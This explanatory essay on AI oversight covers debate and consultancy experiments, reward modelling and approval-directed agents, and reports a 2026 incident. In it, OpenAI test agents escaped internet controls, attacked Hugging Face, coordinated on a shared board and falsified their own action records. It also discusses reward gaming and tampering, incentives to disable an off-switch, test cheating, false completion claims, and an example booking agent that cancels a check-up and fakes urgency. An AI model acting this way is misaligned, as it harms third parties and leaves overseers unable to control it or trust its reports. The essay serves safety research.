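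All four won more often on the side they believed, which seems to support the claim. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The debate verdicts may also reflect the opinions of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which picked the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time, no matter which models were arguing. Models trained on similar text probably share many opinions, so debaters may have won on the side they believed because the judge shared that belief. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the debates led the judge to the truth.

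The 2026 experiment with people gives a more direct test, because it recorded who changed their mind in which direction.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began wrong and ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Began right and ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants corrected mistaken people about as often as debates did. But as the second row shows, a lone consultant defending a false statement talked many people out of a correct belief, while a debater doing so hardly ever did, presumably because an opponent was there to respond. This is what the claim predicts, though the groups were small and the debaters had not been trained to win.

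Training experiments give debate mixed support. Kenton and colleagues instructed one debater, Alice, to give wrong answers, but when trained with rewards she soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. This happened with or without the second debater, Bob, so it shows that correct answers won over the judge more easily, but doesn't show that wrong answers had to be refuted. In a separate experiment, they used the correct answers to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he learned to convince the judge only slowly. A debater who knows the truth may still lose if the judge is hard to persuade or inconsistent.

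They also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge. He invented arithmetic errors in Alice's solutions, the judge accepted them, and training did not correct this. Alice could not reply in that version, and a judge limited to 50 words could hardly redo the arithmetic.

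## How supervising answers differs from aligning agents

In nearly all the experiments on debate and decomposition, the model's job ended when it gave an answer. A wrong solution to a competition problem does no harm until somebody relies on it. An agent takes a series of actions, such as typing commands or sending messages, and any of them may have effects before a person has checked it. Researchers aligning agents therefore ask what an agent will do over a whole task and what goals its training has given it.

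### Learned rewards and theories about goals

One form of this work trains agents on rewards learned from people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes an agent that takes an action, receives an observation such as a camera image, and chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. The rule it uses to choose is its policy, and solving the agent alignment problem means finding a policy that behaves as the user intends.

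Leike and colleagues propose reward modelling, which applies the method behind RLHF to agents. The reward model learns from the user's feedback what the agent should achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it. This approach assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking "yes" may be as hard as working out the answer. Asking for an explanation usually makes checking easier again.

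In one experiment that Leike and colleagues describe, agents learned Atari games from a reward model that no longer received feedback. The reward model's scores kept rising while the real game scores collapsed. They call this reward gaming, because the agent exploits a mistake in the reward model. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering the user's feedback or the computer memory that holds the score. A more accurate reward model can prevent gaming, but preventing tampering may take more secure software and hardware.

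The other form of agent-focused work is theoretical. Researchers study what an agent with a given goal would have reason to do. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task but has a 30 percent chance of being switched off first, which earns it nothing. It earns 7 points on average if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables it. If the designers compensate the agent with 12 points for being switched off, it does best by switching itself off at once. The compensation must be exactly 10 points for the agent to have no reason to interfere with the switch. Researchers have studied similar incentives to ignore side effects, cheat when nobody is watching, escape from containment and create further agents.

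Theory can also suggest remedies, such as having an agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The agent then has no reason to replace that function, because a replacement would lead to results that score worse by the current one. Leike and colleagues hoped that reward modelling would deal with all these incentives together. If any behaviour avoids them, some reward function rewards only that behaviour, but this doesn't show that a model can learn the function. Even with the right rewards, an agent may learn to act as if it had a different goal.

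### Supervising success and supervising thinking

In his 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller contrasted his group's approach with that of most researchers working towards general AI, who trained agents in simulated environments and rewarded them for succeeding at tasks. He called this external supervision and compared it to repeating evolution. The agent implicitly learns how to make decisions, so developers can't tell from a high score what it is trying to do. Tools for inspecting the network might help diagnose failures, but he thought developers might still end up with systems that are hard to align unless they could use those tools in training.

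Internal supervision covers a system's reasoning as well as its results. A bad outcome would then have to come from a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Stuhlmüller considered this a much better starting point, though far from a guarantee. He also hoped to avoid some of the questions that theorists of agency try to answer, such as how an ideal agent should make decisions. A system that imitated human reasoning would be uncertain about those questions wherever people are. He presented the two kinds of supervision as ends of a spectrum and expected practical systems to combine them.

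He later wrote that he should have been more careful, because the talk "mixes up three related ideas":

- Approval-directed agents work in a space that people can understand, and take steps that an expert, possibly with AI assistance, would approve.
- Distillation trains a network to give the answers that a large tree of experts would give.
- Transparency means checking that the distilled network really does what its overseer demonstrated, perhaps by examining its internal workings.

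The correction weakens the original contrast. Distillation discards the steps that people endorsed, so the talk's main argument for safety applies to the tree but not necessarily to the model trained on it.

### Choosing an appointment and booking it

A medical appointment shows how the two problems differ. A patient with a painful knee asks which of three clinics to visit. In a debate, one model recommends clinic A because it has the earliest opening. The other recommends clinic B and shows the judge the line of the patient's insurance policy that excludes clinic A. The judge reads that line and chooses clinic B. If the judge is wrong, the patient can still notice before booking.

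Now suppose an agent makes the booking. The only free slot at clinic B clashes with the patient's heart check-up, so the agent cancels the check-up. It also marks the knee as urgent to get past a waiting list, though nobody told it the knee was urgent. It reports that the patient has an appointment on Tuesday at ten. The report is true, and clinic B is still the right choice. A user who sees only the confirmation will rate the agent highly, and training on that rating will reinforce both the cancellation and the false claim of urgency.

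| | Supervising answers | Aligning an agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge assesses | A claim, that clinic B is the best choice | Everything the agent did to get the appointment |
| When an error shows | Ideally before anyone acts on the answer | Often after the action, perhaps weeks later |
| What the judge must see | The evidence in dispute, here one line of a policy | The actions and their effects, including on things nobody asked about |
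| What researchers assume about the system's goals | It tries to give answers that the judge will accept | It may pursue an unintended goal, especially when nobody is watching |

How much this matters depends on what the agent can affect. Leike and colleagues note that an agent choosing music can do less damage than one cleaning a room, and that a robot arm is more limited than an agent with a web browser. Some actions are too harmful to allow even once, so the agent can't learn to avoid them by trying them. The reward model therefore has to be accurate about actions the agent has never taken, and people may have to give feedback on imagined ones. They also suggest blocking certain actions outright. If the agent loses 5 points for cancelling the check-up but earns 10 for the new appointment, the penalty alone won't stop it from cancelling.

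### Turning actions into questions

A question-answering system can help supervise an agent, because any proposed action can be turned into a question, such as whether the agent should cancel a check-up. Irving and colleagues extended debate to agents this way, with one debate per action during training. If a booking takes 30 actions, a thousand practice bookings would require 30,000 debates, so a model would have to do most of the judging.

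Each debate is also a separate game, so a judge might approve every step of a plan that they would reject as a whole. For example, signing in, opening the calendar and freeing Tuesday morning each sound harmless. If the opposing debater can foresee where a step is leading, it can warn the judge.

Another option is to judge the plan before the agent starts. Leike and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into a part that writes a plan people can read and a part that carries it out once the user approves. The patient would then see "cancel the heart check-up" in time to object. But the second part could still depart from the plan, or run into something the plan didn't cover.

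At each step, an approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would endorse, rather than the one that leads to the best score. If the overseer would object to calling the knee urgent, the agent has no reason to do so, even though that would get an earlier appointment. This works only if the overseer understands what each step will do, so Stuhlmüller allowed the overseer to have help, which amplification could provide.

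Leike's group also proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to train agents when the user can't judge the outcome unaided. The user first trains a simple agent directly. That agent helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which helps evaluate the next, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user would have assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each assistant's task is easier than writing the novel. Leike and colleagues describe the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation.

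Recursive reward modeling shares a weakness with decomposition. If the evaluation leaves out some aspect of the outcome, the new agent may do anything in that respect. When an agent books a doctor's appointment, for example, one assistant might check the doctor's qualifications, another the price and another the date, while none checks what the agent cancelled. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small mistakes by one agent would lead to larger mistakes by the next.

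### Whether a system that only answers is safer

The distinction is also unclear for systems that only answer questions. A distilled answerer could give good answers while pursuing an aim of its own, and its advice can have much the same effect as an action. For example, if a patient always follows the system's recommendation of a clinic, the system is in effect choosing the clinic.

Ought's long-term case for safety depended on process supervision, in which each part of a system is trained on its own task, rather than on a distinction between advice and action. According to Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, "there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions" for artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people across most intellectual work. Ought thought advice was the better thing to work on until such systems arrived.

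A questioner objected that the component models could themselves be misaligned. Ought answered that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed and easier to examine, and that a narrow task, such as deciding whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, is easier to give feedback on and to test. These reasons suggest that the risk is lower but don't rule it out.

### When the answer is right and the actions are not

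Leading AI systems in 2026 are agents that use tools and are trained largely by reinforcement learning. In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent's task was to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof.

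According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already worked out the correct string by cheating. They had also read that the test would check how they obtained it, and many continued an attack on another company's computers for days to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include. Someone judging only the submitted strings would have found them correct and not seen the attack.

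In this test the grader only measured the agents, but OpenAI found a related problem in training. Complex forms of cheating became more common during an earlier run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and training reinforced them. In another case, an agent asked to recreate a software package exploited a flaw in its testing interface and copied the original. Like the cancelled check-up, the copying did not show in the result, and the agent received a high reward.

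*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on their search for solutions.

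A judge has to see more when there are more agents. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board. The first agent treated this as permission and continued. A judge looking only at that agent might see it obey an instruction without knowing that the instruction came from an agent with no authority to give one.

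A judge also needs true records. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the grader to read them. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. Irving and colleagues had written that debate works only if the evidence the debaters reveal can't be false, since debating how a coin landed is pointless if nobody ever shows the coin. The record of an agent's actions therefore has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

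The records were too long and numerous for the investigators to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that METR describes as often unreliable. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. This resembles consultancy, since nobody argued against the agents' account. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and the company set the limits of their inquiry.

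The incident was extreme but not isolated. In a report published in May, METR had documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks.

### Judging what agents do

Some of the evidence from July supports using one model to judge another's actions. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests, but it says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A separate system for reviewing actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Both results come from OpenAI's own checks after the incident. The company had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of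 behaviour, so the results may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked at the time.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using agents at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also making wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, while a grader that checks only the answer gives no credit for these. If clinic B has no free slots, for example, the best a booking agent can do is report that. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

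These graders apply process supervision to actions, and they have the same difficulty with steps that are hard to judge. Copying a file may be routine or theft, depending on whose file it is and what permission the agent has, and a judge who sees only the command can't tell which.

### When the answer is a safety assessment

The most consequential question developers may ask an AI system is whether its successor is safe. Under some plans for controlling very advanced AI, agents would take over more and more alignment research, and each generation would help assess the next. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such plans could fail even if the agents are not secretly working against anyone. Irving is one of the paper's four authors.

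They worry about research that looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody notices. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Deciding what this evidence implies takes judgment, and experts often get such judgments wrong. In most sciences, later results expose these errors, but here they might come to light only after developers had deployed a dangerous system.

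Training on human approval makes the problem worse, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test would learn its purpose from the name. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of attempts. Those failures are fairly easy to catch, unlike a poor judgment about what an experiment means.

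Even sound studies can together support a wrong conclusion if they share the same mistakes, as copies of a model do when they vote on an answer. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If half of each study's risk comes from an assumption they all share, that chance is at least 10 percent. Reviewers may not know which assumptions the studies share.

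Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling can yet handle this. All three assume that a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, but one of those questions might be how far the results of an experiment on a specially trained model apply to a different model. Breaking up the assessment still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are. The methods also lack a satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this by requiring one debater to estimate how the subclaims depend on one another, but that debater may not know about an assumption the subclaims share.

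The paper is an argument and reports no experiments of its own. It proposes testing oversight methods on people without expertise, using problems whose answers experts can check. Another proposal is to have one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then score those studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Reviewers would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but the score would reward agreement with the original research, including any mistakes in it.
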